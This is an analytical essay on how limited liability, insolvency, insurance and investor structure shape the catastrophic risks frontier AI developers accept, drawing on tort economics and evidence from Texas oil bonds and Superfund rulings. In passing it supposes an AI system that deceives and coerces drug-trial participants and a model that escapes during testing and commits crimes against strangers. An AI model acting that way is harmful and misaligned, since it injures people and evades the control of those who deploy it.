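# How liability, insurance and investor structure affect the catastrophic risks an AI company will take

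## How a company's owners can gain from risks that others bear

A company's willingness to take risks, as shown by its choices, depends largely on who collects the gains and who bears the losses, and need not reflect anyone's temperament. When those are different people, a company can benefit from a decision that leaves the world worse off. Economists have long studied this problem in banks, chemical plants and oil wells. It now arises for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

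In October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public. It warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology the company sells, and said the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports these warnings alongside chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. Chakravorti (2026), in the opinion piece *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company counts such harms only as financial losses to its shareholders. A prospectus is meant to inform shareholders, so leaving out other people's losses does not prove indifference to them. But the complaint does identify the two quantities that matter, which are how much the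 owners would lose in a disaster and how much everyone would lose.

### Shares, debts and damages

Shareholders are part-owners of a company. They put up money, elect the board of directors and own whatever remains once the company has paid everyone else. Creditors are those the company owes money to, such as banks, bondholders, suppliers and staff with unpaid wages. A lender can receive at most repayment with interest, while there is no limit to what a shareholder can gain.

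A company that cannot pay its debts may enter bankruptcy, a court process for settling who gets what. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, a guide from the US securities regulator, describes two forms. Under Chapter 7, a trustee sells the company's assets and uses the proceeds to pay creditors. Under Chapter 11, the company keeps operating while it restructures its debts, and the court approves its major decisions. In both cases shareholders are paid last, and their shares usually end up worthless. Under a rule called limited liability, however, shareholders can lose only what they invested in the company. If a company owes $300 billion and has $200 billion, its creditors lose $100 billion and cannot collect it from the shareholders.

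People the company has injured can join that queue of creditors by winning a tort claim, which is a victim's demand for payment over an act or omission that harmed a person or property in a way courts recognize. Even a bystander with no contract with the company can sue. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges made most of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023).

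The usual claim is negligence. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and broke it, and that the breach caused an injury a reasonable person could have foreseen. Courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses, so if a software failure closed thousands of businesses without physical damage, they might not recover their lost revenue. Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays, however careful they were. Shavell (2008) notes in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics, that courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. A version of it also applies to companies that sell defective products.

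Under a negligence rule, a company that takes the required care pays nothing for accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to do less of the dangerous activity. It also has little reason to look for precautions that courts do not yet expect, and Shavell counts research and development among the things a negligence standard handles badly. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) considers this decisive for frontier AI because nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable system safe, and a rule that requires only well-established safety practices gives developers little reason to find out.

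Damages are the money a liable defendant pays. Compensatory damages aim to put the victim back where they were, so a victim with $3,000 of broken property receives $3,000. Courts add punitive damages for especially bad conduct, but economists also see them as a way to make up for harm that goes unproven. If victims can trace only one polluter in four, a polluter that pays exactly for the harm in each proven case pays, on average, for a quarter of the harm it causes. Total damages of four times the harm in each proven case would make its average payment equal the harm.

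Weil would extend this reasoning to disasters that have not happened. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial tricks and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. Suppose the jury also finds that deploying such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so Weil would award each victim $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation. The company would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while it still had the money. Current doctrine generally allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and judges dislike punitive awards that are a large multiple of the harm. Weil concedes that the scheme also requires small accidents to happen before the large one.

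### Costs that fall on outsiders

An externality is a cost that falls on people who are not party to the decision. The standard example is a factory whose smoke damages its neighbors' health. The factory's owners count wages and fuel but not the neighbors' medical bills, so the product sells for less than its full cost and the factory makes too much of it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010) describes two classic remedies. Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of harm they cause. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the parties might bargain instead, for example by having the neighbors pay the factory to emit less, if rights are clear, bargaining costs little and everyone knows the facts. Bargaining is unworkable when a danger threatens billions of people and there is no agreement on its size. A tax is also hard to set. A regulator can estimate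 the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, but Weil observes that nobody can yet measure how much risk a given step by an AI developer adds.

A tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss. It can be an externality for years without hurting anyone, because the exposure is itself a cost. A house below a weak dam, for example, is worth less even before the dam breaks. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this to frontier developers, arguing that they keep the private gains from development but leave the costs of catastrophic risk out of their decisions about when to release a model or how far to scale one up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a developer that postpones a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

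These arguments rest more on economic theory than on measurement. The closest quantitative evidence comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which pooled the judgments of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. Even if companies and governments adopt every cost-effective precaution, the experts put the probability of catastrophic harm above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for five. They assigned primary responsibility for most of the risks to developers and governments. The study describes the ratings as consistent with competitive pressure against precaution. That is a fair reading, but the experts might have given the same ratings simply because they thought the technology was hard to control.

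Care means spending or restraint that lowers the chance or size of an accident. For a frontier developer, it might be longer testing, tighter security or a decision not to release. In economic models, a company spends more on care until the next dollar would save less than a dollar of expected loss, but the company may count only the losses it bears itself. Customers have some protection even without courts, since they will pay less for a product they know to be dangerous. Bystanders lack this protection because they don't buy the product. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that liability therefore matters more where the victims are outsiders. For example, a self-driving car that injures its buyer directly hurts the maker's sales, while a model that escapes during testing and commits crimes against strangers may not.

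### One bet

Suppose a company can take a step, such as releasing a new model, that has a 99% chance of earning its owners $10 billion and a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. If the harm occurs, victims' claims will wipe out the company's entire value of $200 billion, but its owners can lose no more than that. The expected value is the average result over many such bets, calculated by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results.

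| | Chance | Result for the owners | Result for society, owners included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 99% | +$10 billion | +$10 billion |
| Catastrophe | 1% | −$200 billion | −$5 trillion |
| Expected value | | +$7.9 billion | −$40.1 billion |

A catastrophe would cost the owners twenty times what they would gain from success, but even that loss is too small to align their interests with society's. The owners would come out ahead on average if the chance of catastrophe were below about 4.8%, while society would come out ahead only if it were below about 0.2%, or one in 500. Between those two figures, taking the risk benefits the owners on average at everyone else's expense. The owners' gains and losses would be the same even if the possible harm were $50 trillion instead of $5 trillion.

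Experience would correct them only slowly, because a company that took this bet once a year would have about a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for its first ten years. If it did, its record would look like evidence of good judgment.

The figures are invented, though the $200 billion is a plausible size. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. The example is weaker in assuming that only the owners gain when the step succeeds, because new technology usually benefits many people who never pay its inventor. If success brought outsiders a further $41 billion, society too would gain on average, and a rule that deterred the company would do harm. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have raised a similar worry about strict liability and innovation. Weil answers that governments can reward such benefits directly,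 with grants, tax credits or prizes, and that excusing developers from the cost of their risks is a badly aimed subsidy. That seems right, provided governments actually pay the rewards and developers can cut the risk without giving up most of the benefit.

### Disliking risk, misjudging it and profiting from it

The owners in the example accept the bet because they expect to profit from it. They know the odds exactly and do not enjoy risk for its own sake. Their motive is easy to confuse with two other reasons why a company might take or refuse a large risk.

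A risk-averse person prefers a certain $1 million to a coin toss for $2 million. A risk-neutral person values the two equally, because only the average outcome matters to them. Shavell first analyzes liability for risk-neutral parties, to isolate its effect on incentives, and then adds risk aversion. Trout treats firms as typically risk-neutral, but this is a simplification, and strong enough risk aversion can cancel a bad incentive. In the bet above, for example, a founder whose entire fortune is in the company might well refuse to stake $200 billion for $10 billion, even if it would pay off on average.

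Misjudging a risk means getting its odds wrong. Suppose the owners believed the chance of catastrophe was one in 10,000 when it was really one in 100. They would take the bet even if they had to pay the whole $5 trillion themselves, because they would calculate their expected loss as only $500 million. Making them liable for more would not help, but better information or a more skeptical person involved in the decision might.

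The two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, because either can produce the same reckless decision. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested whether bankers before the 2008 financial crisis knew that mortgage securities were unsound and sold them anyway for the bonuses, as many people believed. Bankers who knew this should have been careful when buying their own homes. The researchers took mid-level managers in the mortgage-securities business from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference, traced their home purchases through public records, and compared them with lawyers and with stock analysts who did not cover housing. The managers did not sell before the crash. During the boom they bought second homes and moved to more expensive ones, and they did significantly worse on their housing than the comparison groups.

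So misjudgment played a real part, but the study does not rule out incentives as a cause. As Cheng and colleagues say, the managers' homes are weak evidence of what they thought about loans to much poorer borrowers, and the records do not show whether the managers had hedged their exposure in other ways. The two causes can also reinforce each other, because a lender who profits from not checking borrowers will check even less if convinced that house prices never fall.

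In AI, Amodei's estimate makes plain ignorance an unlikely explanation, at least at Anthropic. But a person can hold a grim view of AI in general and still be too hopeful about one product. Trout lists optimism and overconfidence among the forces that can reduce care, along with competition, the expectation of a government rescue and managers' short terms in office. All of these matter, but the main subject here is the incentive, partly because it would remain even if everyone judged the odds perfectly, and partly because laws, contracts and company charters set it and can change it.

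Limited liability, insurance, the returns that investors seek, and control of the company can all influence that incentive. Each may change what the decision-maker loses in the worst case, what it gains in the best case, or who decides. Limited liability sets the owners' worst-case loss, which is $200 billion in the example. Insurance can reduce that loss further, which weakens their reason to be careful, or it can make them pay in advance through a premium that rises with the danger. Investors who need a few enormous successes may give the best case more weight than an expected-value calculation would. A limit on profits reduces what the owners gain in the best case. If they could keep only $1 billion of the $10 billion, their expected gain of $7.9 billion would become an expected loss of about $1 billion, and they would turn the bet down, unless the people deciding also cared about the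 $9 billion going to somebody else.

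## Limited liability and companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

The owners in the example could lose at most $200 billion, however large the harm. Repealing limited liability would raise that cap but not remove it, because a company and its owners can never pay more than they have.

### The shield, insolvency and subsidiaries

Limited liability protects the shareholders' houses and other investments, but the company itself owes the full damages and must pay until it has nothing left. People without limited liability can also be unable to pay for the harm they cause. A self-employed builder who is liable for burning down a city block, for example, cannot pay for it. Economists call a person or company judgment-proof if they have too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. If a legislature abolished limited liability, victims could pursue the shareholders' other property,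 but only until the shareholders themselves went bankrupt, as the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman pointed out in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991).

A company can also deliberately reduce how much it can lose by putting a dangerous activity into a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. Limited liability then protects the parent like any other shareholder. A $200 billion company that moves a risky project into a subsidiary with $1 billion may have only $1 billion at stake. Hansmann and Kraakman describe this as the main way tobacco and hazardous-waste firms protected their assets. Philip Morris openly said that it created its holding company to "better insulate each business" from the liabilities of the others. But courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make the parent pay.

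Borrowing has a similar effect. In an American bankruptcy, secured lenders, whose loans are backed by particular property, collect before tort victims do. If a company has financed $80 billion of its $200 billion in assets with secured loans, only $120 billion is left for its owners to lose and its victims to claim. Owners can also close the company and take their money out before anyone sues. State law commonly lets claimants pursue former shareholders for three to five years after the company closes, but some hazards take longer to discover.

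### Gambling with lenders' money

Lenders can lose from an owner's gamble too. Risk-shifting means choosing a riskier project because lenders or victims will bear part of the loss. Jensen and Meckling (1976) gave the classic account of how it harms lenders. Suppose a company owes $100 billion, due in a year, and its owners must choose between two projects.

| | Company's value | Lenders receive | Owners keep |
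|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | $120 billion | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| Risky project, success (50%) | $180 billion | $100 billion | $80 billion |
| Risky project, failure (50%) | $40 billion | $40 billion | $0 |
| Risky project, average | $110 billion | $70 billion | $40 billion |

The risky project destroys $10 billion of value on average, but the owners still prefer it because it doubles their expected share at the lenders' expense.

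Jensen and Meckling explained this by treating shares as a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. Shareholders of an indebted company in effect hold an option to buy it from the lenders by repaying the debt. If the company turns out to be worth more than the $100 billion it owes, they repay and keep the difference; otherwise they default and leave the company to the lenders. The option gains value as the possible outcomes become more spread out, because shareholders collect the extra gains and escape the extra losses.

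Lenders who expect the owners to pick the risky project will lend only $70 billion, ignoring interest, in return for a promise of $100 billion. The owners then bear the wasted $10 billion themselves, which gives them a reason to limit their own choices. They may accept loan terms that restrict dividends and further borrowing, or pay for an independent audit. These protections are imperfect, because terms that covered every risky decision would effectively have the lenders running the company. But lenders can always refuse to lend, and Jensen and Meckling remark that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in $10,000.

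Unlike lenders, the strangers a company might injure never negotiate with it, so they cannot charge it more for exposing them to a larger danger. Even if the company has no debt, its shareholders hold the same kind of option against everyone it could harm, because they keep the profits from a risk but can lose no more than they invested. Nobody has made them pay for that option.

### How much care an insolvent company would take

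In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how being unable to pay for harm affects the care a company takes to prevent it. He imagined an electric utility with $100 million of assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. The utility would treat an accident as a $100 million loss, because it could lose no more than its assets, so it might build a plant that should not be built or spend too little on safety.

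His model needs only a few symbols. Let x be the amount a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, H the harm and A the company's assets. Under strict liability, a risk-neutral company chooses the x that makes this sum smallest:

x + p(x) · min(H, A)

A company that spends x on care has an expected total cost of x + p(x) · min(H, A), where p(x) is the probability of an accident, H is the harm it would cause and A is the company's assets. Society as a whole bears x + p(x) · H, and the efficient level of care is the x that minimizes that sum. A company that can pay for all the harm chooses efficient care on its own, because its expected cost is the same as society's.

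Now take a harm of $10 trillion, which is plausible. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone might use AI to release a worse virus. Suppose the chance of disaster is 2% if the company spends nothing on care, and each $1 billion it spends removes about 63% of the remaining risk. The chance of disaster is then p(x) = 0.02 · e^(−x), where x is spending on care in billions of dollars.

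Under this formula, more spending on care is worthwhile until the remaining chance of disaster multiplied by the loss falls to $1 billion. Society would lose $10 trillion, so it is best served by reducing the chance to one in 10,000 (0.01%), which costs about $5.3 billion. For a company that can lose only $200 billion, the same calculation gives a chance of one in 200 (0.5%), at a cost of about $1.4 billion.

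| Company's assets | Spending on care | Remaining chance of disaster | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | 2% | $200 billion |
| $200 billion | $1.4 billion | 0.5% | $50 billion |
| $1 trillion | $3.0 billion | 0.1% | $10 billion |
| $10 trillion | $5.3 billion | 0.01% | $1 billion |

The $200 billion company leaves a risk 50 times the efficient one because the $10 trillion harm is 50 times $200 billion. With this formula, the ratio of the two risks always equals H/A, whatever the starting risk and the cost of care, as long as the company takes some care. Another $3.9 billion of care would spare everyone else about $49 billion of expected harm but save the owners only about $1 billion. A company with $50 billion or less takes no care, so the subsidiary with $1 billion would leave the full 2% risk in place.

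The exact ratio depends on how quickly spending on care reduces the risk. If spending $1 billion halved the risk, $3 billion cut it to a quarter and $7 billion cut it to an eighth, the company would accept a risk of 1% where about 0.14% was efficient, a ratio of about seven (the square root of 50). Shavell's general result is that a company that cannot pay in full for the harm it causes takes too little care, and takes less the poorer it is. This result requires only that care lowers the risk with diminishing returns. The worked figures show how large the gap can become, but its size in any real industry would have to be measured.

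Shavell also separated how carefully a company acts from whether it should act at all. In the worked example, the company would take any step that earned it more than about $2.4 billion, which is its spending on care plus its own expected loss. The step would cost society about $6.3 billion with efficient care, but about $51.4 billion with the care this company would actually take. A product release worth $20 billion would therefore be a good idea with efficient care, but not with this company's level of care.

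A negligence rule helps somewhat. Shavell showed that some companies with assets smaller than the harm will take the required care, because doing so removes their liability altogether. But if courts required the efficient $5.3 billion of care, the $200 billion company would find it cheaper to ignore the standard, at a total expected cost of $2.4 billion. Only a company with at least $3.7 trillion in assets would comply. Courts might reduce the risk more by setting a lower standard. The company would meet any standard up to about $2.4 billion, and that much care would reduce the risk from 0.5% to 0.18%.

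### When poor companies take too much care

Shavell assumed that taking care does not use up money that would otherwise go to victims, which fits a driver who pays attention but not a factory that buys safety equipment. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, dropped this assumption and found that a company facing possible bankruptcy may take too much care as well as too little. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain why. If an accident would take everything the company has, victims cannot collect the money it has already spent on safety. With a 40% chance of an accident, each dollar of care therefore costs the company only 60 cents on average.

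That discount encourages the company to take care, while its small stake in the outcome discourages it. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) finds that in the basic model the discount has the larger effect only when the company's assets are close to the size of the harm or slightly above it. The paper also stresses that a company can take too much care even when an accident is unlikely. But the discount equals the probability of the accident, so, as Trout notes, drawing on later work by Shavell, it does little to encourage care against a rare catastrophe. In the worked example, paying for care out of the same assets lowers the $200 billion company's spending on care, because it leaves the company slightly less to protect, but only by about $2 million. A company with just over $10 trillion would overspend by roughly $100,000.

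A more worrying complication is that the prospect of insolvency can remove the incentive to limit the damage once something has gone wrong. Navigation equipment helps a ship avoid a wreck, and lifeboats reduce the deaths if one happens. In their earlier paper, *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (2003), Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest show that an owner who will be insolvent after any wreck gains nothing from lifeboats and buys none.

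A company may not find it worthwhile to pay for measures that limit the harm from a disaster, even if they would keep it solvent. Suppose a frontier developer worth $200 billion faces a 0.5% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, and spending $1 billion on containment would limit the harm to $100 billion. Containment would reduce society's expected loss by $49.5 billion. But it would reduce the developer's own expected loss only from $1 billion to $500 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer would decline. The 2004 paper adds that a company may drop such measures and overspend on making a disaster less likely. An outsider who saw a large safety budget could easily miss the imbalance.

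### What managers stand to lose

So far we have treated the company as a single owner who cares only about money. In practice, managers make most of the decisions, and they could lose their careers and reputations in a disaster. Shavell adds that the threat of prison may deter people who have too little money for liability to deter them. Companies may also value survival for its own sake, and Trout expects those that do to take more care as their risk of insolvency rises.

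These motives can narrow the gap considerably but not close it. If managers treated the company's failure as a $300 billion loss instead of a $200 billion one, they would reduce the risk in the worked example from 0.5% to about 0.33%. To reduce it to 0.01%, they would have to treat failure as a $10 trillion loss. Fear of failure is also limited because once a disaster is large enough to destroy the company and its managers' careers, making it ten times larger does not add to that fear. Caution can also end managers' careers if a less cautious rival pulls ahead.

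### Making shareholders pay

Shavell suggests, among other remedies, extending liability to people who have assets of their own and some control over the company, most obviously its shareholders. Hansmann and Kraakman argue for ending limited liability in tort but keeping it for ordinary debts, because lenders and suppliers agree to deal with the company and can set their terms. Under the rule they favor, called pro rata liability, each shareholder would owe unpaid damages in proportion to their shareholding. If a $200 billion company caused a $10 trillion disaster, $9.8 trillion would remain unpaid, or $49 for every dollar of shares, so someone with $10,000 invested would owe $490,000.

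They expect this both to improve care and to reduce the overinvestment in dangerous industries that occurs as long as victims bear part of the costs. Individual companies may also grow too large where the danger is a small chance of a mass disaster, like the one at the Bhopal chemical plant in India.

The usual defense of limited liability is that investors would not otherwise risk their savings, especially in small firms. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that most small firms can insure, and that courts could reduce damages when the owners are badly placed to bear them. Some firms would still close, though perhaps a firm should close if it survives only because its victims go unpaid. Hansmann and Kraakman conclude that the merits of limited liability depend on facts that are hard to establish, and that its defenders should now bear the burden of proof.

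Another defense of limited liability is that it saves shareholders the cost of monitoring. Jensen and Meckling observed that if General Motors' shareholders were liable for its debts, each would want to track both the company's liabilities and the other shareholders' wealth. It could easily be cheaper for the company to pay its lenders a little more interest and leave the risk with them. This argument is persuasive for loans, but accident victims receive no extra interest for bearing the risk. A strictly pro rata rule would also reduce the need to track other shareholders' wealth, because a shareholder's bill does not grow when the others cannot pay theirs.

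Share trading is a more serious problem. At a 0.5% chance of disaster, an extra liability of $49 per dollar of shares costs a wealthy investor about 25 cents on average. An investor with no other assets, or with assets that no court can reach, would never have to pay it. Shares would be worth more to these investors, so trading would tend to move shares to them. If trading costs were low, the share price would hardly reflect the danger, and managers would feel little pressure to reduce it. Assigning liability to whoever held the shares when the disaster happened would stop investors from avoiding it by selling afterward, but not by selling or moving their assets out of reach beforehand.

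Two other law professors, Janet Cooper Alexander and Joseph Grundfest, raised problems of this kind in 1992. Alexander focused on how hard it would be to enforce judgments against shareholders scattered across different American states, while Grundfest thought international capital markets would defeat the reform. Shareholders could also move their wealth into forms that bankruptcy law protects, or a parent company could sell a dangerous subsidiary to someone with few other assets. Hansmann and Kraakman anticipated these last two forms of evasion and saw no reason in principle why their costs would outweigh the reform's benefits.

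They may well be right about an accident that costs a few billion dollars more than a company has, since the shareholders of a large company could cover the difference between them. A $10 trillion disaster would be much harder to cover. If courts could collect $2 trillion from the shareholders in the worked example, the owners would have $2.2 trillion at stake instead of $200 billion, and the company would reduce the risk from 0.5% to about 0.05%. That would be a huge improvement, but the risk would still be between four and five times the efficient level. The calculation also assumes that the shareholders would still have the $2 trillion after the disaster, when a disaster on that scale would probably wreck the value of their other investments.

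### If nobody is left to sue

Damages owed after the event cannot deter a company from risking human extinction, because there would be no victims to sue, no court to hear the claim and no money worth collecting. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event. The expected damages for extinction are zero whether or not liability is limited, and multiplying them changes nothing. A company could therefore face ruin in court for killing half of humanity but owe nothing for killing everyone, which is a perverse result. A legal penalty could influence the company's decision to take the risk only if it were imposed before the disaster, as Weil's punitive damages for near misses would be.

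However, the owners would also die, which gives them a reason to take care even without a court's enforcement. Suppose a company has 1,000 owners, and each counts their own death as a loss of $1 billion. Including the $200 billion company, their total loss would be $1.2 trillion. If care reduces risk as it did in the earlier example, they would lower the chance of extinction to about 0.08%, a sixth of the risk they would accept if they could lose only the company.

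The potential loss to everyone else is far larger. Even if each of the world's eight billion people valued their own life at just $1 million, a thousandth of the owners' figure, the total loss would be $8,000 trillion, and the efficient risk would be about one in eight million. The owners would accept a risk more than 6,000 times as high. Counting the loss of future generations would widen the gap further.

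This calculation overstates the owners' incentive, because it adds up the fears of a thousand people as if one person felt them all. An executive deciding alone fears for one life and the lives of family and friends. Fear of death also restrains people only if they think holding back would make them safer. Elon Musk, the chief executive of the AI developer xAI, has said he delayed work on AI and humanoid robots for fear of making the *Terminator* films come true, then decided that it would happen anyway and that "you can either be a spectator or a participant." Someone who believes that rivals will create the danger regardless can expect to die in the disaster and still see little personal benefit in stopping.

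## Evidence from oil, chemicals and banking on what limited liability does

The theory predicts that companies with less to lose take less care. Simply comparing poor companies with rich ones cannot test this, because the two groups also differ in other ways, such as the age of their equipment. The most useful studies use a change in the law that altered how much some owners could lose but did not affect similar owners.

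### Small firms in dangerous trades

A worker who inhales asbestos may not fall ill for thirty years, which gives the employer time to limit what it will have to pay. It can hand the dangerous task to a separate small company, which will have few assets when the victims sue, if it still exists. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs of this after American liability rules changed in the early 1970s. They compared industries with more and less hazardous work, and estimated that attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the United States by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980.

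That is a large effect, but the evidence for it is indirect. The number of small companies in an industry can grow for many reasons, such as cheaper equipment or a fashion for contracting out, and some of these may be stronger in hazardous industries. A count of companies also cannot show whether anyone took less care.

Toxic spills are a more direct measure of harm. In the 1980s and 1990s many American states passed their own versions of Superfund, the federal law on cleaning up toxic waste. Some made polluters strictly liable and others did not. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) found that strict liability made spills and other accidental releases less frequent and less severe. But smaller firms were associated with more releases in the strict-liability states, which suggests that they had specialized in the riskier processes there. The number of small firms had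 not necessarily grown, which is in some tension with Ringleb and Wiggins's estimate, although existing small firms could have taken on the dangerous work without new ones forming.

The main weakness is that states chose their own laws. If states with many spills were quicker to adopt strict liability, a simple comparison would make the law look useless or even harmful. In an earlier version of the study, Austin and Alberini reported that the benefit appears only when the statistical model allows for this, so the result depends on how well they explain why states adopted the law. The data were also fairly coarse. A 1999 version by Alberini and Austin used yearly totals for whole states from 1987 to 1995.

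### Texas oil producers and the bond

In 1965 Midland, Texas, bought 20,000 acres for the groundwater it expected to need one day. According to Inside Climate News, the city later found extra salt in the water and blamed a disposal well owned by Heritage Standard, a small oil company. The state regulator ordered the company to clean up, and in 2010 it filed for bankruptcy.

Many oil producers in Texas could not pay for the damage from even one orphan well, which is a well whose owner has gone out of business without plugging it. Boomhower puts the average damage at about $120,000, mostly from the risk to groundwater, but warns that this estimate rests on strong assumptions. Around 2000, two-fifths of Texas producers had annual revenue below about $86,000, according to figures Boomhower compiled in the online appendix to a study of the industry.

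In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond or similar security. A bond is a promise by an insurer or bank to pay the state, up to a fixed sum, if the operator fails to deal with its wells. Under the Texas Natural Resources Code, the sum is $25,000 for an operator with up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 wells, and $250,000 for 100 or more. Insurers set the price based on the operator's finances and safety record, so the law gave operators more to lose and gave insurers a reason to check them.

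In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) measured the effects of the Texas rule by comparing operators that had to comply at different times. Each operator had to comply when it next renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, and operators with early and late months were similar in output and size, so any sudden difference between them during that year was probably due to the bond.

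Many of the smallest operators left the industry, while the largest barely reacted. The table shows the share of operators that left in each year starting in March.

| Operators by size | 2001 | 2002 (bond introduced) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Output fell by about 5% among the smallest 80% of operators once the bond applied to them. The smallest 60% also transferred nearly 16% of their leases to unrelated operators in the year of the change, compared with 9% in neighboring years. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower suggests that this production may have done more harm than good.

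Companies leaving the industry abandoned 65% fewer wells for each lease they had operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25% overall and by a third among the smaller operators. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that large drillers' violations did not change meaningfully, as the theory predicts for companies that could already pay for the harm they caused.

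Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well out of control, fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighboring Louisiana as a comparison. This result is the weakest because half the blowout records lack the permit number needed to link them reliably to a company. Boomhower could therefore study only statewide totals, and could not tell whether the newly bonded operators were responsible for the improvement. The figures for violations and abandoned wells are more convincing because they separate small operators from large ones. However, they are still before-and-after comparisons in one state, and they do not distinguish between companies taking more care and careless companies leaving.

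The bonds did not solve the problem. An operator with 100 wells posts $2,500 per well, while plugging a typical well costs between $22,000 and $180,000. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports that Texas has a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells and that another 159,000 wells are inactive. Capital & Main reports that across oil-producing states, the money companies have set aside covers less than 2% of an estimated $151.3 billion in cleanup costs.

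Large companies can also pass their old wells to small ones. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracked well transfers in California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania between 1992 and 2023. A typical well changed hands every 13 years. Wells that earned little were the most likely to be sold, and they tended to go to companies with low revenue. After a sale, wells produced about as much as similar wells that had not changed hands, but they were five percentage points less likely to be plugged (Ford School of Public Policy, *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks*, 2026).

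The sales may have an innocent explanation, which is that a small company may run an old well more cheaply than a large one. That would explain the sales better than it explains the wells being left unplugged. Still, sellers may choose to sell the wells that are hardest to plug, so the change of owner may not account for all five points.

### A ruling that protected parent companies

Companies can also put a hazard in a subsidiary, and in 1998 the Supreme Court made this safer for them. Superfund lets the US government charge the owner or operator of a toxic site for its cleanup, which costs $43 million on average at the sites on its priority list. Federal appeals courts had disagreed about when a parent company counted as an operator. In regions with about half the country's plants, a parent counted if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. Elsewhere, the government had to pierce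 the corporate veil, which usually required something like fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself.

The ruling gave new protection to parent companies in the first group of states and changed little in the second. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) compared toxic releases reported from 1994 to 2003 by plants in the two groups that had the same parent or handled the same chemicals. Their data covered nearly 7,000 parent companies. After the ruling, plants with newly protected parents put 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than they otherwise would have. For plants whose parents were listed on the stock market, the increase was about 17%. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, so a regional boom or a local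 change in attitudes to pollution is an unlikely explanation.

Akey and Appel then asked whether the plants were producing more or taking less care. Output and employment hardly changed, but the plants became about 15% less likely to make improvements that reduce waste at its source, such as modifying equipment. Record-keeping and maintenance schedules, which can also limit pollution but cost less, stayed the same, so the parents had apparently saved money on expensive precautions.

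The details also fit the theory. Limited liability protects a parent company only if its subsidiary cannot pay, and the extra pollution came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills. It also came mainly from companies whose executives' pay packages gained value when the share price became more volatile. Those executives personally owned something like the option Jensen and Meckling described.

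The 5% to 9% figure is a rough estimate, because plants report their own releases and nearly 85% of the observations had no ground pollution. But the penalties are for false reports, not high ones, and among plants that were already polluting the ground before the ruling, the increase was still between 7.5% and 9.6%. Comparisons within smaller groups, such as weak subsidiaries alone, are less reliable than the main one because, as Akey and Appel caution, the newly protected subsidiaries in these groups differed from the comparison subsidiaries in several other ways.

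The figure also measures the effect of only a small legal change. Parent companies in the first group of states already had a good deal of protection before 1998, and the separate rules on handling waste at working plants stayed in force throughout. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate how much cleaner the plants would be if parents were fully liable for their subsidiaries.

### Bankers with more or less to lose

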